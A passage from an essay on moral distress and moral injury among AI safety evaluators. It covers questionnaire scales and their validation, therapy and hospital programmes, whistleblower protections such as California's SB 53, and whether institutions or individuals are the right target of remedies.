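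Researchers derived the cutoff of 27 on the Moral Injury and Distress Scale more carefully. Norman reports in *Background on Moral Injury* that they used data from 645 people who had all reported a potentially morally injurious event. According to the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies' page *Moral Injury and Distress Scale (MIDS)* (2024), 76% of those at or above the cutoff had clinically significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but only 46% had impaired functioning. The researchers had no independent test for moral injury, so they chose the score that best identified people with post-traumatic stress, depression, severe guilt or impairment. A high score is therefore a good reason for a clinician to talk to someone, but weak evidence that the person's distress has a moral cause.

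The Outcome Scale's provisional cutoff of 37 comes from a single Australian military sample. Boston University's *Moral Injury Outcome Scale (MIOS)* (2022) describes it as one standard deviation above the average and warns that the right score may differ in other groups. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, gives tentative bands of 14–28 for mild symptoms, 29–42 for moderate and 43–56 for severe.

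The Outcome Scale's own validation data show the risk of comparing scores across different groups. As expected, Americans who had experienced a potentially morally injurious event averaged higher (33.6) than Americans who had not and who answered about another stressful event (20.9). But Israeli participants who had experienced a potentially morally injurious event averaged only 14.6, below both American groups. A safety team that averaged 20 could look badly hurt compared with these Israeli participants and healthy compared with the Americans who had experienced such an event.

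### Questions that fit and questions that do not

Some questions would work for safety staff unchanged. *Association of potential morally injurious events, moral injury and somatic symptoms* gives the opening questions of the Outcome Scale, which refer to an experience that "went against your moral code or values" and don't mention war. The experience can be something the person did or failed to do, something they saw others do, or something another person did that they suffered from directly. Statements such as "I blame myself" and "I lost trust in others" would also make sense to an evaluator, as would an item from the health professionals' scale about being troubled by having acted against one's own morals or values.

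Researchers have already used the Outcome Scale outside the armed forces. *Validation of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale in acute care nurses* tested it on nurses, and *Moral injury in animal care workers* used it partly because it measures exposure and symptoms separately. The scale is probably the best starting point for safety staff.

Other items need new wording. "I feel betrayed by other health professionals whom I once trusted" could be adapted, but it should probably become two statements, one about colleagues and one about the company's leaders, since the two groups betray people in different ways. The same scale has an item about guilt over failing to save someone from serious injury or death. An abuse investigator might be able to answer it as it stands, but for an evaluator whose model has not hurt anyone, it would have to become something like "I feel guilty about exposing people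 to a serious risk."

Items about bed capacity, patients' families or betrayal by fellow service members don't apply to people who work outside hospitals and the military. The religious items cause a less obvious problem. The health professionals' scale includes the reverse-scored statement "Compared to before I went through these experiences, my religious/spiritual faith has strengthened". An atheist evaluator who strongly disagrees gets the item's maximum of 10 points, as if they had lost their faith.

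Vlckova and colleagues found more symptoms of moral injury among atheists, and the scoring of that item could explain part of the difference. At Duke, people with no religious affiliation were also more likely to leave the scale unfinished. *Assessing moral injury in health care workers living in secular societies* (Fradley, 2025) names this scale as one of only two standard measures that researchers have used with healthcare workers.

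The most misleading items may be those that safety staff understand but agree with for reasons other than moral injury. An evaluator might agree with "I cannot be honest with other people" because of a confidentiality agreement. "I have lost faith in humanity" is meant to measure a loss of trust after a particular wrong, but someone who thinks competing companies are about to cause a catastrophe might agree with it as a forecast. Agreeing with either item raises the score on the Outcome Scale. Interviews could reveal why people agreed. A high alpha would not rule out the problem, since people can answer several items consistently for reasons the scale isn't meant to measure.

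### How researchers grade severity

In 2019 Litz and Patricia Kerig proposed a continuum in which moral challenges cause moral frustration, moral stressors cause moral distress, and potentially morally injurious events can cause moral injury. Distress and injury differ mainly in how badly the problem disrupts someone's life. Litz's consortium later used the continuum in designing the Outcome Scale, so the scale ends with questions about work, friendships, family and daily activities. An evaluator who reads about a rival's careless release might feel moral frustration, and losing an argument over testing time could cause moral distress. If the evaluator signed a misleading report and could no longer work or keep up friendships because of it, that would be moral injury.

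VanderWeele and colleagues treat moral injury as moral distress that persists. They use "moral trauma" as a general term, with persistence and severity as separate dimensions, and call the experience behind the distress a "morally traumatic experience." They propose the term "moral injury disorder" for cases where the injury also impairs a person's life out of proportion to what their culture or religion would expect, but accept that this term might turn a moral problem into a medical one.

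The same person can be classified differently under the two schemes. Suppose an evaluator is still troubled by a report two years later but works well and has a happy home life. VanderWeele and colleagues would call this moral injury because it has lasted. Under Litz and Kerig's scheme, it would more likely count as moral distress because it has not disrupted the evaluator's life. A study of safety staff could report much more moral injury under the first scheme than the second, so researchers would need to choose one before collecting data.

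VanderWeele and colleagues also drafted 17 questionnaire items, which they had not yet tested. Seven establish whether someone has a moral injury, and ten describe the symptoms. To qualify, a person has to agree at least somewhat with one of the first six, such as "I question the goodness of institutions", and say that they are still troubled by what happened. The event must also have happened long enough ago. Safety staff could easily meet these criteria, because many people who study AI companies doubt the goodness of institutions, and those doubts may be well founded.

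The change to the American diagnostic manual does not settle how severe a case must be. VanderWeele and colleagues report that the board of the American Psychiatric Association approved the change on 13 December 2024. Harvard's announcement dates it to September 2025, presumably because the new text came out then. Under the new text, moral problems include "experiences that disrupt one's understanding of right and wrong", or of the goodness of oneself, others or institutions.

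This wording is close to VanderWeele and colleagues' definition of a morally traumatic experience. The category has no minimum duration, number of symptoms or questionnaire score, so a clinician could use it for an evaluator who sought help over a single report, even if the evaluator met no definition of moral injury.

### What it would take to validate a scale

None of the validation studies described here tested AI safety staff as a group. The checklist in the 2026 survey of people working on global problems is useful for counting complaints, but it is not a scale for moral distress or moral injury.

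Researchers usually have to retest a scale when they move it to a new occupation, even a similar one. *Adaptation and Testing of a Military Version* refined the 2019 moral distress measure for military critical care nurses and tested it on 245 of them. *Examining Moral Injury in Legal-Involved Veterans* did the same with the Events Scale for veterans in the legal system. Nursing students have their own moral distress scale, and Timmins describes an Italian version for students who had failed to graduate on time, which includes authoritarian teaching as one of its five themes. Evaluators at AI companies would presumably need questions suited to their situation as well.

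Researchers should start by interviewing safety staff about the worst conflict between their job and their values, and what changed afterwards. The interviews should include people who left, people who are happy in their jobs, and people in several roles, because abuse investigators and alignment researchers face different conflicts. After drafting the items, researchers could ask a few people to think aloud while answering, as the study of dietitians did with three participants. That would be the easiest way to find out whether people take "I cannot be honest with other people" to be about shame or about a contract that limits what they can say.

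The next step is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together. It could show whether safety staff's shame, anger at leaders and fear of AI are separate problems or one general unhappiness. Litz and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 200 people for the confirmatory stage, in which researchers check the pattern on a new sample. Mantri and colleagues split their 181 participants into groups of 90 and 91 and acknowledged that the groups were small.

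Finding enough people would be difficult. If researchers wanted 200 people for each of two stages and 30% of those they invited took part, they would have to invite more than 1,300. That is more than the estimated 1,100 full-time staff of AI safety organisations in 2025, though that figure is not a count of safety staff at AI companies. Researchers would probably have to combine several companies, include former employees and use a short questionnaire. They could also test whether a small group answers in the same way as a larger one, using a method that Litz and colleagues applied to a sample of 118 Australians.

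Comparison groups would show whether the scale responds specifically to moral events. They should include staff whom leaders had not overruled and people with no morally troubling event to report. The second group would answer the symptom questions about some other stressful experience, as 70 of the American participants did for the Outcome Scale. Without this group, researchers could not tell how much of a score comes from ordinary stress. Researchers should also repeat the questionnaire after a short interval, which Litz and colleagues did with only 18 people for the Outcome Scale.

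Separating moral injury from burnout and depression would be the hardest part. At Duke, scores on the health professionals' scale correlated with scores on another moral injury scale (0.65) and with burnout (0.57). Mantri and colleagues took both correlations as signs that the scale worked, because they considered burnout a similar concept. In safety staff, a similar correlation with burnout would be a concern, because the sceptical view is that burnout explains most of their distress. Scores on the Moral Injury and Distress Scale also correlated with post-traumatic stress (0.67) and depression (0.60).

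A later analysis of the 645 people behind that scale's cutoff found 33 with severe moral injury symptoms. Only about three of them had normal scores for both post-traumatic stress and depression, so ordinary questionnaires would have flagged nearly all of the 33 as unwell. A moral injury scale can still help a clinician see what the suffering is about. But to justify a separate measure in safety staff, researchers would have to show that it predicts something burnout and depression scores do not, such as who resigns after their objection is overruled. Oelhafen and colleagues call for study designs and statistical methods that address this kind of confounding.

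All of this depends on honest answers, and staff may not answer honestly if they can be identified. Safety teams are small, and in a team of seven, a job title and a start date may be enough to identify someone. An outside university or institute would have to hold the data and publish results only for large groups. It should also let people choose from broad categories of event, because a written account of a disputed release could identify its author or break a confidentiality agreement. If the employer ran the survey, the staff with most reason to fear their employer would probably report the fewest symptoms, so the worst workplaces could have the lowest symptom scores.

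## What should be done: treat the person or change the institution?

Suppose a confidential survey showed that half the evaluators at an AI company were in serious moral distress. The company could offer them counselling, or it could give them the six weeks of testing they had asked for. If the distress is mainly a health problem, counselling is a sensible place to start. Jameton, however, saw nurses' distress as a sign that the hospital was doing something wrong. On his view, counselling might calm a nurse who had to suction the airways of a patient who was never going to recover, but it would not address the problem because the hospital would continue the treatment.

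### A signal, an illness or a fitting response

In *The moral significance of moral distress*, Brown and Solbakk (2026) sorted 67 papers by how they evaluate moral distress. Only two, both by Jameton, treat it mainly as a sign that an institution has failed morally. Another 39 evaluate it by the harm it does, such as burnout, poor sleep and resignations. Most of the rest discuss its possible benefits or how staff can become more resilient.

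The first two readings imply different standards of success. If distress is a harm to manage, a mindfulness course that halves a safety team's distress scores has worked. If distress is a signal, the same course may have made things worse, because the evaluators still get one week for their tests and management now hears fewer complaints.

Brown and Solbakk prefer a third view, that distress can be a fitting response. An emotion is fitting when the situation warrants it. Grief fits a death, so a grieving person needs to live with the loss, while a phobia is out of proportion to the danger and is worth overcoming. Moral distress is fitting when something actually keeps a person from doing what morality requires. Brown and Solbakk think that nobody should try to eliminate fitting distress, except in extreme cases. In their view, colleagues and managers should acknowledge that it is justified,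 help the person act on it where possible, and otherwise help them bear it.

They illustrate the mistake they want to avoid with a man who tells an unflattering story about a woman in public. When she gets angry, he tells her to calm down because anger will only make things worse. He may be right, but he has not considered whether he wronged her. A manager makes the same mistake by offering a meditation app subscription to someone who objects to a launch.

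An evaluator's distress is fitting only if the moral conviction behind it is sound and the constraint is real, so a company can't tell whether the distress is fitting without examining the objection itself. It may take years to find out whether a model was dangerous, but the company can discuss now whether one week was an acceptable amount of time to spend checking.

The test is stricter for lasting distress, or moral residue. Building on work by the philosopher Lisa Tessman, Brown and Solbakk suggest that moral residue is fitting only when a person has done something unthinkable, meaning something it would be wrong even to consider. An evaluator who lost an argument about the schedule could fittingly be upset that week, but two years of torment over it would probably not be fitting, and a therapist could reasonably help them let it go. Lasting distress could be fitting for someone who knowingly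 hid a grave danger to the public.

Safety teams should not treat distress as evidence of good character. Brown and Solbakk come close to doing so when they say it would be troubling if a clinician felt no inner conflict over a severely impaired newborn whom every available treatment might wrong. But people differ in how strongly they feel things, and Epstein and Delgado were right that an untroubled nurse may be just as moral as a distressed one. A team that admired distress would also give its members a reason not to recover.

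### Adaptive Disclosure for veterans

Adaptive Disclosure is one of the few treatments for moral injury tested in randomised trials of more than a hundred people. Standard PTSD therapies often assume that a distressing belief is distorted and help the patient challenge it. Litz, Rusowicz-Orazem and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adaptive disclosure, a combat-specific PTSD treatment, versus cognitive-processing therapy* that this can go wrong after a moral injury, because sometimes the patient really is to blame.

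In Adaptive Disclosure, the patient imagines confessing to a compassionate person whose moral judgement they respect, such as a trusted relative, and then speaks that person's reply aloud. The imagined listener often expresses alarm and disappointment, but also tells the patient to make amends and reminds them of the good they have done. If someone else committed the wrong, the listener shares the patient's anger and hopes the patient can move on. Between sessions, patients carry out small acts of repair, such as volunteering.

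The 2021 trial assigned 122 US Marines and sailors with PTSD to this therapy or to a form of cognitive processing therapy, an established treatment. PTSD symptoms improved by almost the same amount in both groups. The researchers concluded that the new therapy was no less effective, but the margin of error came within a point of the 10-point difference they had set as the limit for that conclusion. They had also calculated that they needed about 200 participants, and many of the 122 missed the final assessment.

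A later version of Adaptive Disclosure added letter-writing and compassion meditation. *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (Litz, Yeterian and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 174 veterans whose PTSD involved moral injury or the loss of comrades. The comparison group had the same number of sessions of a supportive therapy that dealt with everyday problems and avoided the trauma. By the end of treatment, 57% of the Adaptive Disclosure group had probably recovered their ability to function at work, at home and socially, compared with 36% of the comparison group. For PTSD symptoms, the figures were 15% and 3%.

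The advantage did not persist at the three-month and six-month follow-ups. Only 84 of the 174 veterans completed the six-month assessment, so the trial provides little evidence about who stayed well. The comparison group also improved, which suggests that an ordinary supportive therapist can help a good deal.

Williamson, Kothari and colleagues (2025) reviewed the whole field in *Moral injury prevention and intervention* and found no gold-standard treatment. Nearly all the trials they list involved soldiers or veterans. The exception tested a six-hour self-forgiveness workbook with 102 American university students, and it reduced self-condemnation among those who had wronged someone. This trial may be the closest match for an office worker who regrets signing a report, though the students knew whom they had hurt and could apologise.

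### What hospitals have tried

Moral distress consultation follows Jameton's reading more closely than most programmes do, because it aims to find out what is stopping staff from doing their jobs properly. *Moral Distress Consultation Services* (Amos, Whitehead and Epstein, 2024) describes the service at two American hospitals, where any clinician can page it at any hour. Two trained consultants hold a one-hour meeting with the people involved, who discuss the causes of their distress, identify the barriers to acting and look for ways around them. Some problems go to senior managers. But the hospitals do not track whether anyone carries out the agreed steps, and one consultant wished leaders would stop seeing the staff who took part as "whiners or complainers".

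In *Effect of a Moral Distress Consultation Service on Moral Distress*, Epstein, Shah and Marshall (2021) evaluated 21 consultation meetings. They compared 30 surveys from staff before a meeting with 116 from people who had attended one, and found a small but statistically significant fall in distress. Staff felt no more empowered. The result is tentative because participants were not randomly assigned, but it is what one would expect from meetings that let people speak without changing who has authority.

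In a more ambitious study, *Evaluation of Interventions to Address Moral Distress* (2023), Wocial, Miller and colleagues offered nine ethics discussions over three weeks to staff on each of four hospital units, and posted each unit's distress scores on the ward every week. Scores improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers invited 354 people but could analyse data from only 31, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. In interviews, participants valued what they had learned and the sense of community.

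Moral resilience training aims to change how nurses respond to moral conflict. In the Mindful Ethical Practice and Resilience Academy, developed at Johns Hopkins University, nurses attend six four-hour workshops over 12 weeks, according to AACN's *Program Demonstrates Sustained Impact on Moral Resilience* (2023). They practise mindfulness and rehearse difficult conversations. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study examines program effects of ethical practice and resilience* reports on a follow-up that surveyed 245 nurses up to six months after the course. The nurses had become more resilient and more confident about ethical problems, and less exhausted, depressed and angry. The review *Interventions to promote resilience and passion for work in health settings* classes the original study as quasi-experimental, meaning that nurses were not randomly assigned to the course, so other differences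 between them could explain some of the gains.

An evaluator might well benefit from such a course, because objecting clearly to a senior executive is a skill and some objections succeed. But becoming more resilient doesn't give an evaluator any say over the launch date.

Most of the research has this limitation. *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals* (Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of attempts to reduce moral distress. In 24, the programme helped staff around the time of the troubling event, and in seven it dealt with the aftermath. Only one study tried to remove the cause beforehand. Five of the 32 worked at the level of the whole organisation. The reviewers point out that researchers have mostly not tested organisational remedies, so the lack of evidence for them doesn't show that they fail.

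*Caring for Caregivers*, a review of research on burn teams, calls organisational measures the most promising protection and reports that narrower programmes have limited effect without safe staffing. This is plausible, but much of the evidence is correlational. For instance, supportive leadership is associated with lower distress, but happier teams may also rate their leaders more kindly.

None of these studies tested a treatment or programme on technology workers. The therapy trials required a PTSD diagnosis, which many distressed safety staff would not have, and the hospital studies involved people who can see the patients affected. These studies are a reason to run trials at AI companies, but they are weak evidence of what those trials would find.

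### Therapy for people who fear AI

Safety staff can already get some help designed for people like them. Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit, runs free peer-led groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In 2026 it made AI safety workers one of its main audiences for groups planned for November, and considered offering the groups to employers as a staff benefit. It said that earlier rounds, for a wider audience, suggested that participants could gain four to eight productive hours a week. Productive hours are a poor measure of success for safety staff, because their most common complaint is that they cannot stop working.

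In December 2026 a clinician announced a plan to train therapists to work with AI researchers. Ramaiz (2026) wrote in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* that people in AI often spend their first few therapy sessions explaining their job. The Frontier Therapist Network will give licensed therapists two free online classes, on 2 and 9 January 2027, and publish a directory of those who complete them. It is looking mainly for therapists in California, New York and London. Two classes can teach a therapist what an evaluator does, but probably not how to treat moral injury.

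A shortage of suitable therapists may not be the main obstacle. One coach who works with people in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, reported only about a dozen enquiries outside conferences in nearly five years. A directory for the same community lists 80 providers. Some people may not know about these services, and others may think they are too busy or not ill enough to seek help.

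The therapist's method also matters. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that a common exercise, asking clients to weigh the evidence for and against a fear, can fail with people who study catastrophic risk. The exercise usually helps a client who worries that a friend who hasn't texted back no longer likes them, because the client sees that the fear is exaggerated. But someone who studies catastrophic risk has often spent years on the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. If the therapist asks them to consider it again, they may reach the same conclusion and feel that nobody has listened.

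Greenberg makes much the same point about fear that Litz and colleagues make about guilt. The therapist starts by assuming that the painful belief is false, but it may be true. Some of the client's other beliefs may still be worth challenging. An evaluator may have good reasons to think that AI could kill everyone, but no good reason to think that taking Sunday off makes this more likely. A therapist can question the second belief without having an opinion on AI.

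A client can also accept that the danger is real and ask whether constant alarm helps to reduce it. Greenberg compares such people to Olympic athletes, who badly want to win but still rest, because training at the limit every day would injure them. The comparison is persuasive about overwork, but it is less helpful for an evaluator who is ashamed of something they signed, since they might rest well and still be ashamed.

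Discussing technical problems with peers can also provide emotional support. A person from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people with the same job at different companies compared technical problems, as far as commercial secrecy allowed. This person found the meetings emotionally supportive, though that was not their purpose, because nobody was dealing with a difficult safety problem alone. Evaluators at rival AI companies could easily try the same thing.

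### Voice, power and trust

An institutional remedy can fix one problem and leave others in place. Staff may be unable to speak up, they may speak up but have no influence over the decision, or they may no longer believe what their leaders tell them.

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 was about voice. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, all but two of them from OpenAI, and six did so anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

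- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity that people had already earned
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body
- to let staff discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

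If companies kept these commitments, an employee who thought it right to warn the public would face a much smaller obstacle, but an evaluator who wanted six weeks of testing would still get only one week.

California turned part of this into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating when employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken another part of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and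 inform directors about reports every quarter.

These rules would protect the invented evaluator only in some situations. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an evaluator who told the attorney general that a safety report was seriously misleading would have a strong claim to protection. A complaint about a short testing period might not be protected unless the testing broke the company's published safety framework or left a specific danger unexamined. The rules do not protect telling a journalist. An engineer with no safety duties may also be unprotected, even if they notice the problem first.

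SB 53 at least moves some of the risk of speaking up from the employee to the company. Ethics workers in earlier research had to bear that risk alone. But employees who are allowed to speak may still not be heard. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to challenge policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel and expect a considered reply from senior officials. In 2016, 51 of them used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and the policy did not change. A similar channel at an AI company would have helped the evaluator who remembered, after the first release, that nobody had answered the argument. Forcing leaders to give reasons might by itself reduce distress, but it would not ensure that the evaluator's view prevailed.

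Outside evaluators can do more to build trust. If an independent organisation repeats an employee's test and gets the same result, leaders will find it harder to dismiss the employee as anxious. An outsider with access to the right records could also check whether a company is keeping its promises. If an outsider had been able to publish the Superalignment team's actual share of OpenAI's computing power every few months, the team would not have had to rely on the company's word.

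However, access alone doesn't give outsiders authority. Moving evaluation out of the company, as at the AI Security Institute, removes the conflict between an evaluator's findings and their employer's profits, but evaluators still face deadlines and fear, and still lack power over a release.

Only changing who decides would address the lack of power. A board could, for example, set a minimum testing period in advance and require executives to ask publicly for permission to shorten it. Such a rule would act before the distress begins, an approach that Lang-Illievich and colleagues found only one study had tried. But evaluators can be wrong, and a delay that prevents no harm still keeps a useful model from people who need it. A rule about testing time is easier to defend than a personal veto because it ensures that someone looks for danger without assuming they will find it.

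Trust is probably the hardest of the three to restore. Williamson and colleagues warn that staff may feel betrayed again when an organisation claims to have learned from an event but doesn't act on the recommendations. A company that opens a dissent channel and ignores the concerns staff raise through it could therefore do more harm than one that never opened it. After a broken promise, a small commitment that outsiders can check does more to restore trust than another large promise.

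### Does therapy keep people in harmful jobs?

A critic could object that therapy helps a company carry on as before. Suppose the evaluator is close to refusing to sign another report, but after ten sessions sleeps better, accepts that some things are beyond anyone's control, and signs. The company has kept an experienced employee and avoided an awkward refusal, for much less than the cost of a five-week delay. Supporters of mental health services for AI safety sometimes invite this criticism when they justify the services by the working hours lost to distress.

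The criticism is strongest when the employer chooses the therapist and judges the therapy by how many employees stay. It also applies to some resilience training, which can teach people to endure a bad arrangement that their managers could change. Companies should therefore pay for care without choosing the therapist or learning who uses the care, and they should not treat counselling as an answer to an employee's objection.

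The need to change the institution is a weak reason to withhold care from the person. Someone who cannot sleep, or who is thinking about suicide, needs help this week, and reforming an AI company may take years or never happen. Leaving people in pain so that they will keep protesting would use them to put pressure on their employer. It might not work either, since exhausted people often go numb or leave quietly, and their resignation doesn't change the company's schedule.

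Good therapy does not always make people more compliant. A patient in Adaptive Disclosure has to work out what would repair the wrong. For an evaluator, that could mean correcting the record or telling the board, and for some it would mean leaving. People also think more clearly about such choices when they are not desperate. The therapist's job is to help the patient decide, and a patient who stays because the work seems worthwhile has not necessarily been fooled.

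Treatment and reform compete for attention because counselling is cheaper and managers can announce it sooner. One safeguard is to keep the therapist's notes private while the company separately logs every safety objection, who decided it and their reasons. If the evaluators then feel better but the same objection has been overruled before three releases in a row, the board can see from the log that the problem is still there.
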